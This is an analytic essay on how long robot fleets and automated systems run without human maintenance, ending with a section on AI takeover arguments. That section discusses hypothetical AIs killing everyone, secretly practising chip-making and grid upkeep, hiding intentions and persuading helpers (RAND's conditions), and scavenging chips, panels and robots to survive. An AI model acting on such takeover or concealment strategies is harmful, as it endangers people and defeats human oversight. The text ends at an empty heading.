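Before a robot removes a cartridge, the system confirms that the spare is the right type, moves the computing work elsewhere, and cuts off the power and coolant. The robot grips the cartridge before it releases any connection, so that nothing can float away. It pulls the cartridge out with limited force, inspects the empty bay and pushes in the spare. After electrical, optical and leak tests, the new cartridge gets trusted software and runs a trial job on a separate network before it starts normal work. The whole replacement takes 45 to 100 minutes, and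 checks take about a third of that time.

The hardware makes each movement easy. *Blind-mating* connectors have guides that align the two halves as the cartridge slides in, so a robot doesn't have to see the contacts or plug in cables one at a time. The robot uses its camera to find markings that show where to grip. A latch replaces a row of screws, and a sensor confirms that the latch has closed. A second release mechanism lets the robot remove the cartridge if the latch jams.

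Turyshev allows 3 to 7.5 kg of added weight per kilowatt for these features and the robots, about 7 to 13% of the weight of the working hardware. But upgrading the processors every four years takes 1.25 tonnes of new cartridges a year, compared with 12.5 tonnes for replacing whole spacecraft.

The study recommends specialised machines for repetitive work, because a humanoid would be slower and harder to test. General-purpose robots would deal with unusual problems. On Earth the choice is less clear, since almost all existing equipment has screws, cables and covers made for human hands. A humanoid might be the only practical way to automate servicing in an old factory, but a new factory could be designed not to need one.

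Even well-designed repairs sometimes fail. If 99% of them succeeded, a one-megawatt data centre would have about four failures a year that its robots couldn't resolve, and a thousand-megawatt one would have about 4,000. Turyshev therefore sets a limit of one such failure in 1,000 operations and would prefer one in 10,000.

Retries help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a robot's first attempt fails 5% of the time, and three more attempts, the last two with another tool and another robot, each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, one operation in 20,000 remains stuck. But if a tenth of the first failures come from a bent connector that defeats every attempt, about one operation in 200 remains stuck. At 400 operations a year, that is two a year instead of one every 50 years. Adding a second way to release the part therefore helps more than repeating the same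 attempt.

People on the ground have used Dextre, a two-armed robot outside the International Space Station, to replace batteries and cameras. On a nine-point scale of technical readiness, Turyshev rates such remote-controlled work at 7 to 9, automatic machinery that could change cartridges hundreds of times at 3 to 4, and a robot that repairs another service robot at 2 to 4.

### How shared failures limit a service fleet

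Extra service robots make it more likely that a fleet has enough in working order at any time. The maintenance workload of the one-megawatt data centre takes less than a fifth of one robot's working time, but Turyshev recommends at least three or four robots so that one breakdown can't stop all maintenance.

Suppose there are four robots, each available 95% of the time, and the work requires any two. If they fail independently, at least two are available 99.95% of the time. Turyshev calls this result optimistic, because all four may share software, tools, rails and a power supply. Let A be the availability with independent failures and q the chance that a shared failure has put all the robots out of action together. The availability of the service fleet is then approximately

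availability = (1 − q) · A.

Extra robots can bring A very close to 1, but they don't reduce q, so the availability can never exceed 1 − q. The table gives the hours per year with fewer than two working robots:

| Service robots | No shared failures | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 854 | 862 | 933 |
| 3 | 64 | 72 | 150 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 92 |
| 6 | about a minute | 9 | 88 |

If the robots fail independently, going from four to six reduces the outage from four hours a year to about a minute. If shared failures also stop the robots 1% of the time, the two extra robots reduce it only from 92 hours to 88. The owner would then do better to spend the money on a second power supply, or on different control software for half the robots.

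Software updates can make many robots fail at once, because a fleet usually installs the same update everywhere. Turyshev recommends trying each update on an unimportant machine first, then extending it to one group at a time and reversing it automatically if something goes wrong. This reduces the number of robots that a bad update stops, though it doesn't make bad updates less likely.

### Who repairs the repairer?

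A service robot breaks down too, so it needs another robot to repair it, which in turn needs a third. This regress sounds endless, but robots that can repair each other need surprisingly few extra machines. Suppose every robot in a fleet, including the service robots, requires a share r of one service robot's time. The number of service robots S needed for N working robots is

S = r · (N + S), which gives S = r · N / (1 − r).

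If a robot needs 20 hours for a repair that takes a technician two, then r is 0.02 for the thousand robots from the first section, each of which fails every 1,000 hours on average. The fleet then needs an average of 20.4 service robots at work, with 20 repairing the original thousand and 0.4 repairing other service robots. The arrangement becomes impractical if repairs are so slow that r approaches 1, because the service robots would then spend nearly all their time repairing each other.

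The calculation assumes that a working robot is always available to start the next repair. Two robots with the same failure and repair times, each able to repair the other, would last about three years on average before both were broken at once. By the same calculation, four such robots would last more than a thousand years. But if a shared fault stopped all four once every ten years on average, and nobody outside the group could fix it, they would last only about ten years, and adding more robots would make almost no difference.

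The availability formula does not show this danger, because q can stay small only if someone or something ends each shared failure. An automatic restart may be enough after a software crash. For harder cases, Turyshev's plan includes tow points that work without power, joints that another robot can replace, a complete spare robot and a visiting repair spacecraft. People are the last resort. A fleet with no outside help would have only its internal measures, and the first shared failure they could not fix would be permanent.

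The robots would also be unable to repair some faults. If robots that fail every 1,000 hours could repair 99% of their faults, the fleet would shrink by half in about eight years. With a repair rate of only 90%, this would take less than ten months. Both estimates assume an unlimited supply of spare parts.

Turyshev's service robots also depend on delivered parts. Turyshev expects them to need slightly more than one major replacement a year, such as a set of joints, at about 100 kg each. The whole data centre would need between 5.3 and 9 tonnes of deliveries a year, and its store of common spares would last about six months without them. After that, the robots could take parts from broken machines, as the technicians did in the earlier example. But that fleet kept shrinking even with perfect swaps, and the robots would do no better because they can't make new gearboxes.

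## How long automation would run if everyone withdrew

If everyone who serves a robot fleet left at once, the fleet would keep working until it ran out of the first thing that people provide. That could be materials to work on, help with exceptions, energy, consumables such as welding tips, or working parts. The *unattended running time* is how long a system keeps doing useful work with no human action at all. It is roughly the shortest of five times:

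T = min(T_materials, T_exceptions, T_energy, T_consumables, T_parts).

A factory with ten years of spare gearboxes but only two hours of sheet steel therefore runs for two hours.

The formula slightly overestimates how long a fleet would run when two random causes act at similar rates. If exceptions alone would stop half the fleet in 30 days, and broken parts alone would do the same, the two together would stop half of it in 15 days.

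### Limits for five systems

The table applies the formula to five systems. For fleets and groups of stations, it gives the time until half the machines have stopped. For the welding line and the single drone, it gives the average time until work stops. M marks figures based on records of real equipment, S marks manufacturers' specifications and service intervals, and E marks estimates from the assumptions explained below.

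| System | Materials | Exceptions | Energy once the mains fail | Consumables | Working parts | First to run out with the mains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-body welding line | 0.5–2 hours (E) | 1–10 hours (E) | None (E) | 6–11 hours (E) | 2–8 weeks (E) | Materials |
| Warehouse robots | Minutes to hours (E) | 3–29 days (E) | 2–10 hours (S) | 1–13 weeks (S) | 1–4 months (E) | Materials |
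| Robotaxis | None needed | 1–35 hours of driving (E) | 15–30 hours (M) | 1–4 weeks (E) | Months (E) | Exceptions |
| Drone in a dock | None needed | 2 weeks to 4 months (E) | A few hours (S) | 7 weeks or more (E) | 6 months (S) | Exceptions |
| Solar monitoring stations | None needed | 1–5 years (E) | No limit (E) | 5–10 years (E) | 1–3 years (M) | Working parts |

The welding line would stop soonest because its robots work in series. Suppose 300 robots produce one car body a minute. A rack of 30 to 120 panels lasts between half an hour and two hours. If each robot averages 1,000 hours between stoppages that need a person, the whole line averages one every 3.3 hours. Each body has about 4,500 spot welds, so each robot makes 900 an hour, and its copper tips wear out after perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 welds, or about 6 to 11 hours. At ABB's figure of 400,000 hours between failures, one of the 300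 arms would still break about every eight weeks, and the welding guns and cables fail more often than the arms.

If everyone withdrew, warehouse robots would run out of work long before they broke down. Where robots bring shelves to human pickers, untouched shelves would queue at every station within minutes, though the robots could keep moving for days or weeks. The range for exceptions comes from the decay curve in the first section, with an intervention needed every 100 or 1,000 hours. The consumables figure shows when cleaning and servicing are due, but many robots would run well past that point.

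For robotaxis, the upper limit of 35 hours assumes perfect remote advice. If each car truly needed an answer every two hours and nobody replied, half the fleet would be stranded after about 1.4 hours of driving. Waymo says its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies, so the fleet should last longer than that. The cars would also need help less often on empty streets, without cyclists or double-parked vans.

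The drone estimate uses the earlier example of eight flights a day and a battery that wears out in 50 days, though a worn battery would still allow shorter flights. It assumes that one flight in 100 to one in 1,000 ends with a problem that a person has to fix, such as a landing beside the dock. The operator would also have to program the flights in advance, because a system that waits for a person to approve each flight would stop immediately.

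### People leave but the power stays on

In the first case, somebody keeps the grid running but nobody touches the five systems. The welding line stops within about two hours. The warehouse robots stand in queues, although most of them still work. The robotaxis stop within about a day because they rely on depot workers to plug them in. Only the drone and the monitoring stations last more than a few days.

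A company could postpone the first limit by stocking more material, as FANUC did for the machining cells it advertised as able to run for 30 days, but production would then stop at the next limit. A welding line with a month's supply of panels, and carts to deliver them, would still stop within hours because of an exception. If software resolved every exception, worn-out welding tips would stop the line later the same day. The line would also jam once the paint shop stopped accepting finished bodies.

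### The grid fails too

A large grid would probably last about a day without its staff. By then the welding line would have stopped and the warehouse robots would have run out of work, so the power cut would do little to reduce their useful output. The robotaxis would be standing still or nearly out of charge.

The drone's limit falls the most, from weeks or months to a day or two. The backup battery in its dock lasts only a few hours. Energy also becomes the limit on how long warehouse robots can move at all.

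A solar-powered monitoring station would keep taking measurements for years, but its readings would stop reaching users within days, because they travel by radio or satellite to ground stations and servers that need mains electricity. The station's useful running time is therefore years only if recording data for someone to collect later counts as useful work.

### An AI directs the repairs

In the third case, the grid has failed but a capable AI can direct the surviving robots. The AI itself needs electricity, and a data centre's diesel would last only a few days. After that, it would need an off-grid solar supply like the one described earlier. Almost everywhere, energy therefore still limits how long the robots can run, however good the AI is at repairs.

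Suppose one warehouse has such a supply, sized for the thousand robots in the earlier example. Those robots use 4.8 megawatt-hours a day. A server with eight AI chips draws about 10 kilowatts, or 0.24 megawatt-hours a day. If one server were enough to run the AI, it would add 5% to the demand.

The AI could make the robots last much longer without repairs by using fewer at a time. If 100 robots work while 900 wait switched off, and each working robot lasts an average of 1,000 hours, one fails every ten hours. The reserve then lasts 9,000 hours, or just over a year. If each working robot lasts an average of only 100 hours, the reserve lasts a little over five weeks. Both figures assume that the AI keeps the stored batteries charged and that broken robots don't block the others.

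Clearing stoppages requires robots with hands. If all thousand robots are running and each stops once every 100 hours, the floor has ten stoppages an hour. If a humanoid took an hour to clear each one, about ten humanoids would be busy at any time, while others charged. Few warehouses have that many, though the number is not huge.

The humanoids would also have to be far more reliable than current ones. The robot that Tommoro Robotics tested needed help about every 137 seconds. If humanoids stopped that often and each stoppage took another humanoid five minutes to fix, they would need more help than they could give each other. A capable AI would prevent many of these stoppages by making better decisions. If each humanoid stopped only once every ten hours, it would need less than 1% of another's time.

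If robots could clear exceptions themselves, the supply of working parts would limit how long the fleet ran. Taking parts from stopped robots could keep much of the fleet running for a year, and perhaps a third of it for five years, if the robots could replace motors and gearboxes. No robot has publicly done this on an ordinary industrial arm. Usable batteries might run out sooner than other parts, because the batteries in stopped robots would be as old as those in working ones.

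| System | Power stays on | Grid fails after about a day | Grid fails, AI directs repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding line | Up to 2 hours: materials | No change | No change |
| Warehouse robots | Minutes to hours: materials | No change in output, but movement ends within 2 days: energy | 1–2 days: energy. With solar power, 5 weeks to several years: exceptions, then parts |
| Robotaxis | 1–30 hours: exceptions or charge | No change | 1–2 days: energy. With solar power and robots to plug them in, days to months: exceptions |
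| Drone in a dock | 2 weeks to 4 months: exceptions | 1–2 days: energy | With solar power, months: batteries |
| Solar monitoring stations | 1–3 years: parts | No change, if recording is enough | 1–3 years, or longer if a robot can reach them |

All the figures in the last column are estimates, and the longer ones are the least certain. They are based on the AI having the right robots, tools and power supply in one place on the day people leave. Warehouse robots that carry shelves have no hands for repair work, and the arms in a car factory are bolted to the floor, so they can't move to a machine that needs repair.

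### Ships without engineers

Nobody has tested these estimates by abandoning a factory, but engineers have studied and built machines meant to run alone. Cargo ships are a useful comparison because their engines are large, hot and full of moving parts. Many crews leave the engine room empty overnight and rely on alarms in the engineers' cabins.

The EU-funded MUNIN project (2012 to 2015) designed a cargo ship to cross oceans without a crew. Its engine would have to run for 500 hours, or nearly three weeks, without anyone touching it. *Final Report* (Schmidt, Fentzahn and colleagues, 2015) describes an engine room with three diesel generators, a system that recovers waste heat and a pump jet in case the main engine fails, and concludes that such a room is technically feasible.

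The project's tests were too limited to show that the engine would last 500 hours. The team interviewed engineers, ran software on recorded data from a ship simulator, and presented part of the maintenance plan with storyboards and posters. It never tested whether the software could prevent a fault, because there was no way to send commands back to the simulator. Schmidt and colleagues also saw a serious problem in extending the software to more faults, since different faults can look very similar and may need opposite responses.

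BahooToroody, Abaei and colleagues later used alarm records, maintenance records and logbooks from three working Mediterranean cargo ships, all 14 to 18 years old, to estimate how long the main engine could run without human intervention. Their estimates in *Prognostic health management of repairable ship systems through different autonomy degree* (2022) were 3, 17 and 47 weeks, depending on the ship's degree of autonomy.

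The three results differ mainly because they count different events. The 3-week figure includes every inspection the crew made, on the assumption that an unmanned ship could not do without them. The 17-week figure leaves out inspections but still includes scheduled maintenance, and the 47-week figure includes only failures and unplanned replacements.

An abandoned engine would probably run for more than three weeks, since going unchecked doesn't by itself stop an engine, but for less than forty-seven, because that figure comes from an engine the crew inspected and serviced throughout. The forty-seven weeks is also an average. With the study's fitted values, the chance of avoiding both a failure and an unplanned replacement drops below 90% after just under seven weeks.

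*Identifying and eliminating weak points in ship's machinery plants* points to the underlying difficulty, a lack of reliability data that corrects for the crew's work. Failure records for warehouse robots and welding arms have the same limitation because they also come from machines that people maintain.

The American defence research agency DARPA has built a ship with no room for people. The *Defiant* is 55 metres long, and DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* says it should be able to operate at sea for up to a year without human intervention. An engineer at the shipbuilder Serco told Naval News, in *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant*, that the goal was 90% reliability over a year. If disabling failures occur at random, this goal means an average of about nine and a half years between them.

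The *Defiant*'s record is still much shorter. Its first ocean voyage, in September 2025, covered 1,100 nautical miles in five days. It sailed about 1,000 more that month and then spent part of the winter in Long Beach, where engineers made changes to improve its reliability. In late March 2026 its control software was in acceptance trials. The ship can connect to a fuel hose with nobody aboard, but DARPA's refuelling method still needs people on the other vessel.

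### Offshore platforms

Unmanned offshore platforms have a much longer record. They stand over oil and gas wells and pipe the output to larger sites. Nielsen (2016) sorted them into five types in *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms*, a study by the engineering firm Ramboll for Norway's petroleum directorate.

| Type | Equipment | Typical visits | Maintenance on board per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processing equipment, fire-water system, large crane, helicopter deck | Weekly to almost daily | No figure |
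| 1 | Helicopter deck, crane, sometimes a separator for testing wells | Every 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 hours |
| 2 | Crane, no helicopter deck or processing | Every 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 hours |
| 3 | No crane, shelter or processing | Every 6–24 months | Under 500 hours |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck | Twice a week to every 2 weeks | No figure |

From type 0 to type 3, platforms need fewer visits as they carry less equipment. Type 4 is an exception because these platforms are usually close to shore, so their designers had less reason to avoid visits. The intervals between visits therefore reflect convenience as well as need, and a platform wouldn't necessarily stop on the day of a missed visit. Nielsen describes the figures for type 3 as theoretical.

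Three early type 2 platforms, each with only one to three wells, produced 98 to 99.5% of the time over three years. Unplanned maintenance ranged from none to 345 hours a year, and planned maintenance from 2 to 434 hours. A simple, fairly new platform can evidently run for a year with almost no maintenance.

Equinor, the Norwegian energy company, runs a platform called Oseberg H with one or two maintenance campaigns a year, according to Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2*. Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan* reports that the platform has no processing equipment and that its designers used corrosion-resistant alloys extensively. But people still monitor and control its normal activities from a central control room on another platform, and maintenance crews arrive on a ship with a gangway, according to the Norwegian safety regulator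 Havtil.

Offshore engineers and MUNIN's designers disagree about redundancy. MUNIN's designers wanted plenty of backup equipment, whereas Nielsen recommends almost none and advises owners to buy fewer, more reliable machines. Both can be right, because a backup makes total failure less likely but adds repairs. Suppose a pump runs for a year on average before it fails at random. One pump has a 37% chance of lasting a year. If two pumps run and either is enough, the chance that at least one lasts the year rises to 60%, but an owner who repairs every failure averages two repairs a year instead of one. Backup equipment therefore suits a ship that nobody can reach, while fewer machines suit a platform where each visit is expensive.

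The common problems Nielsen lists also explain why ordinary automation would struggle. Diesel engines and hydraulic systems cause downtime, so owners prefer to power a platform by cable from another site. Mistakes by visiting crews who don't know the platform are another major cause of downtime. Some safety equipment adds visits because somebody has to check it regularly.

### Buoys, weather stations and ocean drones

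The closest thing to an experiment on abandoned machines involved a line of moored buoys that the United States maintains along the equator in the Pacific to help forecasters detect El Niño. The ship that serviced them went out of use in 2012, according to *Landmark buoys across tropical Pacific Ocean get makeover*. By March 2014, after a couple of years of limited maintenance, the array was delivering only 28% of its data, according to *The Revitalized Tropical Atmosphere-Ocean Array (TAO)*.

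The TAO array recovered once crews returned. GOOS's *NOAA TAO Equatorial Pacific Ocean Data Availability Exceeds Targets* reported that data availability was above 50% by the end of July, after three service cruises, and that after six cruises it had been above 80% since November. This is good evidence that the lack of servicing had caused much of the loss.

If the array started at its 80% target and took two years to fall to 28%, its output halved about every 16 months. That is the main basis for the one-to-three-year figure in the first table. Without people, the decline might be faster, because some maintenance continued during those two years, or slower, because the fishermen who had damaged buoys for decades would also be gone.

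The pandemic interrupted servicing in other oceans. India cut its buoy cruises to 33% in 2020 but kept 73% of its network working, according to *Sustenance of Indian Moored Buoy Network During COVID-19 Pandemic*. The director of an American ocean-monitoring programme warned in Inside Climate News' *Q&A* that about half of the programme's more than 60 moorings would be at significant risk of losing data or equipment by the end of that year unless crews could service them. Both cases suggest such equipment deteriorates over a year or two rather than a few weeks.

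In Antarctica, snow is often the problem. *UW-Madison AWS 2021-2022 Field Season*, by Mikolajczyk, Welhouse and colleagues, describes a network of 58 automatic weather stations. When the team had to cancel its work in West Antarctica, two stations there had already stopped transmitting and needed raising because of heavy snowfall. Two stations elsewhere had failing wind instruments. *The Automatic Weather Station and Polar Climate and Weather Station Field Season*, by Welhouse, Lazzara and colleagues, reports that by the 2024–25 season the team had gone six seasons without a significant presence in West Antarctica.

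Equipment that uses little power can run on batteries through long dark periods. The monitoring huts of AVERT, a project in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, draw only about 8 watts, so a full battery, holding roughly 17 kilowatt-hours, lasts about three months without sunlight. The same battery would run one 200-watt warehouse robot for less than four days.

Ocean drones use little power and do very simple tasks. An Argo float drifts deep in the ocean and rises about every ten days to transmit its measurements. It rises and sinks mainly by pumping oil in and out of a bladder to change its buoyancy. A float can last around five years but surfaces only about 180 times in that period. Saildrones use wind to move and solar panels to power their electronics, and can stay at sea for up to a year. In 2019, one sailed around Antarctica in 196 days while people on shore supervised it.

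The Argo fleet has about 4,000 floats and needs roughly 800 new ones a year. Boyer reviewed ocean observation during the pandemic and found that autonomous platforms maintained coverage over days to months. But the pandemic interrupted the supply of new platforms, and longer-term observations suffered critical losses.

### Mars rovers and the Voyager probes

NASA's rover Opportunity landed on Mars in January 2004 for a mission of 90 Martian days and worked until June 2018, when a dust storm blocked the sunlight from its solar panels. Wind had cleaned dust off the panels several times before that. Its twin, Spirit, got stuck in soft sand in 2009. Engineers couldn't free it or tilt its panels towards the winter sun, and they last heard from it in March 2010. Spirit needed a push, and without one it ran short of energy, which shows how one limit can lead to another.

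These rovers worked for years without repairs, but they drove very little each day. Opportunity covered about 45 km in 14 years. A robotaxi driving Waymo's average of 190 miles a day covers that distance in about three and a half hours.

NASA's Mars helicopter, Ingenuity, provides a rough check on the drone estimate. It charged from a solar panel, and nobody could service it. NASA planned up to five flights, but Ingenuity made 72 between April 2021 and January 2024, when it damaged its rotor blades on landing. A docked drone flying eight times a day would make 72 flights in nine days, slightly less than the shortest estimate in the table. However, flying is much harder on Mars, and Ingenuity was an experiment.

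The two Voyager probes, which NASA launched in 1977, have run longest and were still sending data in 2025. They have duplicate computers and radios, and their generators run on radioactive decay, so they need no sunlight and have no moving parts. The generators produce about four watts less each year, so engineers have switched off heaters and instruments to keep the rest working.

The probes also depend on people billions of kilometres away. In November 2023 a faulty memory chip made Voyager 1's data unreadable. Engineers took about five months to find the fault, move part of the software to other memory and get readable data again. Without them, Voyager 1 would still be flying but would have sent nothing useful since.

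Some recovery is automatic. In July 2023 a mistaken command pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth, and the probe was due to correct its aim by itself in October. Engineers restored contact in August, but the automatic correction would probably have worked without them. The probe's designers could plan for a misaligned antenna because they knew it might happen, but someone had to diagnose the memory fault.

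### Why ordinary fleets are not built this way

Most owners have no reason to pay for this kind of endurance, because a technician can reach their machines cheaply. One industrial arm needs about five and a half hours of maintenance a year, according to FANUC's service times. At $100 an hour, doubling every service interval would save $275 a year. If the improvements added $5,000 to the price, the owner would need 18 years to recover the money, but the arm is due for an overhaul after eight years.

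Offshore, a visit requires a helicopter or a ship and depends on the weather, but owners still often choose to keep people on site. Nielsen counted only five unmanned platforms among Norway's 99, compared with about a quarter in the American part of the Gulf of Mexico, where many platforms have a single well. Nielsen attributes the low Norwegian number to the size of the fields, their distance from other infrastructure, the deep water and the regulations.

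Existing machines are also hard to convert. MUNIN's *New Ship Designs for Autonomous Vessels* (2015) concluded that refitting an ordinary bulk carrier to sail unmanned was not very realistic, because the costs were too high for the benefits. A new ship can have different engines and more backup equipment, but MUNIN's plan still included engineers on shore and a team that could take control remotely.

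Working speed also limits how long robots can run without people. A robot arm could wear more slowly if it made fewer welds an hour, and a warehouse robot could save its battery by carrying lighter loads, but owners buy these machines for their output. An Argo float completes one dive cycle every ten days, which would be far too slow for a line welding car bodies.

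## What the dependence means for AI takeover arguments

An *AI takeover* is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against people's wishes. Some researchers think it could kill everyone. If it did, the AI systems would face the same limits as the abandoned fleets in the last section, and they would also have to keep their own computers running and eventually replace them.

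AI takeover arguments reached the general news in September 2026, when researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic because he considered its work too dangerous. According to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, another Anthropic employee then put the chance of human extinction through AI within ten years at more than 10%. Critics complain that such predictions contain few details, and the predictions often don't explain who would run the power stations after people died out.

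### An AI that kills its maintenance crew

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in a post that both sides can lose a conflict. People run the power grid and make the chips AI needs, so an AI that killed everyone today would soon destroy itself.

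The grid would fail long before the chips. Most large grids would probably go dark within about a day, and a data centre's diesel would last a few days more. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the processors that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. An AI with its own power supply would therefore have years to learn how to make chips, while one that relied on the grid would have almost no time.

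AI Impacts accepts that an AI might work out how to do all these jobs, but points out that it would be risking its existence on skills it had never tried. Suppose the chip supply chain needs 500 separate skills, and the AI has a 99% chance of getting each one right the first time. Its chance of getting them all right is less than 1%. Good robot hands would not change this much, since most people have good hands and still have to learn a trade. The risk is smaller if a failed attempt only causes a delay, and a large stock of working chips would give the AI plenty of time to try again.

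The AI could also practise making semiconductors and maintaining a power grid before it attempted a takeover. Chipmakers and power companies want to automate this work anyway, and hardly anyone would be alarmed by an AI that practised it because its owner had asked it to. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals, which may be true if the project is secret.

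Perhaps the AI would not care whether it survived. AI Impacts replies that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power, though it concedes that some people kill others and then themselves. A more worrying possibility is that the AI overestimates its abilities. If it wrongly believed that its robots could run a chip plant, it might kill everyone and then shut down a few years later.

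### RAND's four conditions

RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, and left aside whether it would try.

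They concluded that it would be extremely hard but that they couldn't rule it out. The AI would have to

- have extinction as its objective,
- control the physical systems that create the threat,
- persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and
- survive and operate without human maintainers.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. The last one matters because the first attack would leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, many of them in isolated places, so the AI would have to keep working long after society had collapsed. According to the RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down" by then.

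RAND's argument is stronger than AI Impacts' in one way. AI Impacts gives a reason for a sensible AI to hold back, whereas RAND argues that even a suicidal AI would probably fail, because it would lose power before it finished. But both arguments are about present infrastructure. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without intending to.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, objects to the order of events. It argues that an AI that had already taken control could make some people do the work for it, and would be in no hurry. If that is right, the AI need not meet the fourth condition before it takes over, because it could afterwards have people build the robots that would later replace them.

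### Living off salvage

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complains that its author never tried to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooked obvious partial solutions. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant worked through one such solution, scavenging.

In one scenario, everyone suddenly dies, but an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann survives on a single chip connected to a solar panel. It uses two robots to collect chips and panels from nearby houses, and later from data centres, which hold hundreds of millions more chips. Each chip with a panel runs another copy of the AI, and the robots build more robots from salvaged parts. The participant claimed that panels work for 30 years and that chips can last for decades if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. Students have already built robots for $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal under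 remote control.

The AI would then have decades to develop a chip industry, which could be much simpler than the present one. For example, it could use machines that draw circuits with a beam of electrons. These machines are far easier to build than those used in the most advanced commercial method, which relies on extreme ultraviolet light, and they produce finer detail. They are far too slow for a chip company, but an AI with plenty of time could run millions of them in parallel.

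A second participant objected that none of this could happen because the power would fail within two weeks. The first replied that the story included a solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Ordinary rooftop systems switch off in a power cut, but a resourceful engineer could rewire one with car batteries and other common parts. The second participant had missed this assumption and conceded that an AI with off-grid solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though perhaps "painfully and slowly".

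That concession doesn't settle how much equipment the AI would need. An AI as able as von Neumann might need much more than one chip. The eight-chip server from the last section draws 10 kilowatts, so in a sunny place it would need about 50 kilowatts of solar panels, enough to cover the roofs of roughly five to ten houses. It would also need 160 kilowatt-hours of storage to get through 16 hours without useful sunlight, about as much as two or three electric cars hold. Two robots might well be able to collect and connect this equipment, but if the AI started out in an ordinary data centre, they would have to finish within a few days.

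The robots are a weaker point than the chips. In the earlier example, two robots repaired each other and each ran for 1,000 hours between failures. It took about three years on average before both were broken at the same time. If each ran for only 100 hours between failures, this would happen after about 17 days on average, and the AI would have no working robots left.

To escape this, the robots would have to multiply faster than they broke down. If each robot builds others at a rate b and breaks beyond repair at a rate d, both at random, the chance that a group of n robots eventually dies out is

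P = (d / b)^n,

provided that b is larger than d. If it isn't, the group is certain to die out. Suppose a robot takes two months on average to build another and lasts six months. Two robots then have a one in nine chance of dying out. If they last only three months, the chance rises to four in nine. Starting with 20 robots instead of two would cut it to about 0.03%.

Nobody can put real values into this formula, because no robot has built a comparable robot from household scrap. But the formula shows how much an AI would gain by preparing, and an AI that could plan ahead would have no reason to start with only two robots and a single panel.

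### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a more demanding milestone in a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined a *self-sufficient AI* population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

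AI systems that survived by salvage would not be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense until they could make the things they had been scavenging. They would first have to repair the power stations and buildings they already had. They could then fit more copies onto the same chips by making their code more efficient, but they would eventually run out of such improvements. Further growth would require new chips, starting with mining high-purity quartz, and new power stations to run them. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare events such as geomagnetic storms.

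Whether AI meets Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency also depends on what companies have actually installed. If an AI could run a power station through robots but people still did the work, it would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt full automation within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because the industry has few regulations and is keen on new technology. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

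Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, considers this far too soon. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 interview, sets out his disagreement with Cotra. Lee gives self-sufficient AI a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Lee bases this mainly on years of writing about robots. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where robots from Starship, boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour, were delivering lunches. They worked so well that he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects that the company needed time to make them reliable and easy to repair, and still had to pay people to look after them.

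One company's experience is thin evidence for a 50-year forecast. Lee is cautious because he expects AI systems to have too few physical bodies, not because he doubts AI itself. Cotra recalled in the interview that Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI systems had the necessary mental abilities within ten years.

### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoids are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, as was the case with driverless cars. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so a much better AI could quickly put many of them to work.

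Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Robots can dance fairly easily but have trouble picking up a fragile object with exactly the right force. The interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned the common reply that engineers can compensate with other sensors. Driverless cars, for instance, use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

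Remote control offers a partial test of who is right. If a robot fails at a job on its own but can do it when a person steers it, the problem is its software. Student-built robots can cook under remote control, which supports Cotra's view on housework. It provides little evidence about whether such robots' hands could replace the gearbox of an industrial arm, or keep doing such work for years.

Lee puts at least as much weight on endurance. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Humanoid makers have so far published only short records, which give no reason to doubt him about current models. But he accepts that having more robots can partly make up for lower quality. Cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if someone fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs.

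Cotra and Lee both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, and she would push back her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next few years. Lee is watching the number, cost and repairability of humanoids. If their number rose rapidly, he would conclude he had been too pessimistic, even if the robots were not very good.

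### If robot production doubled every year

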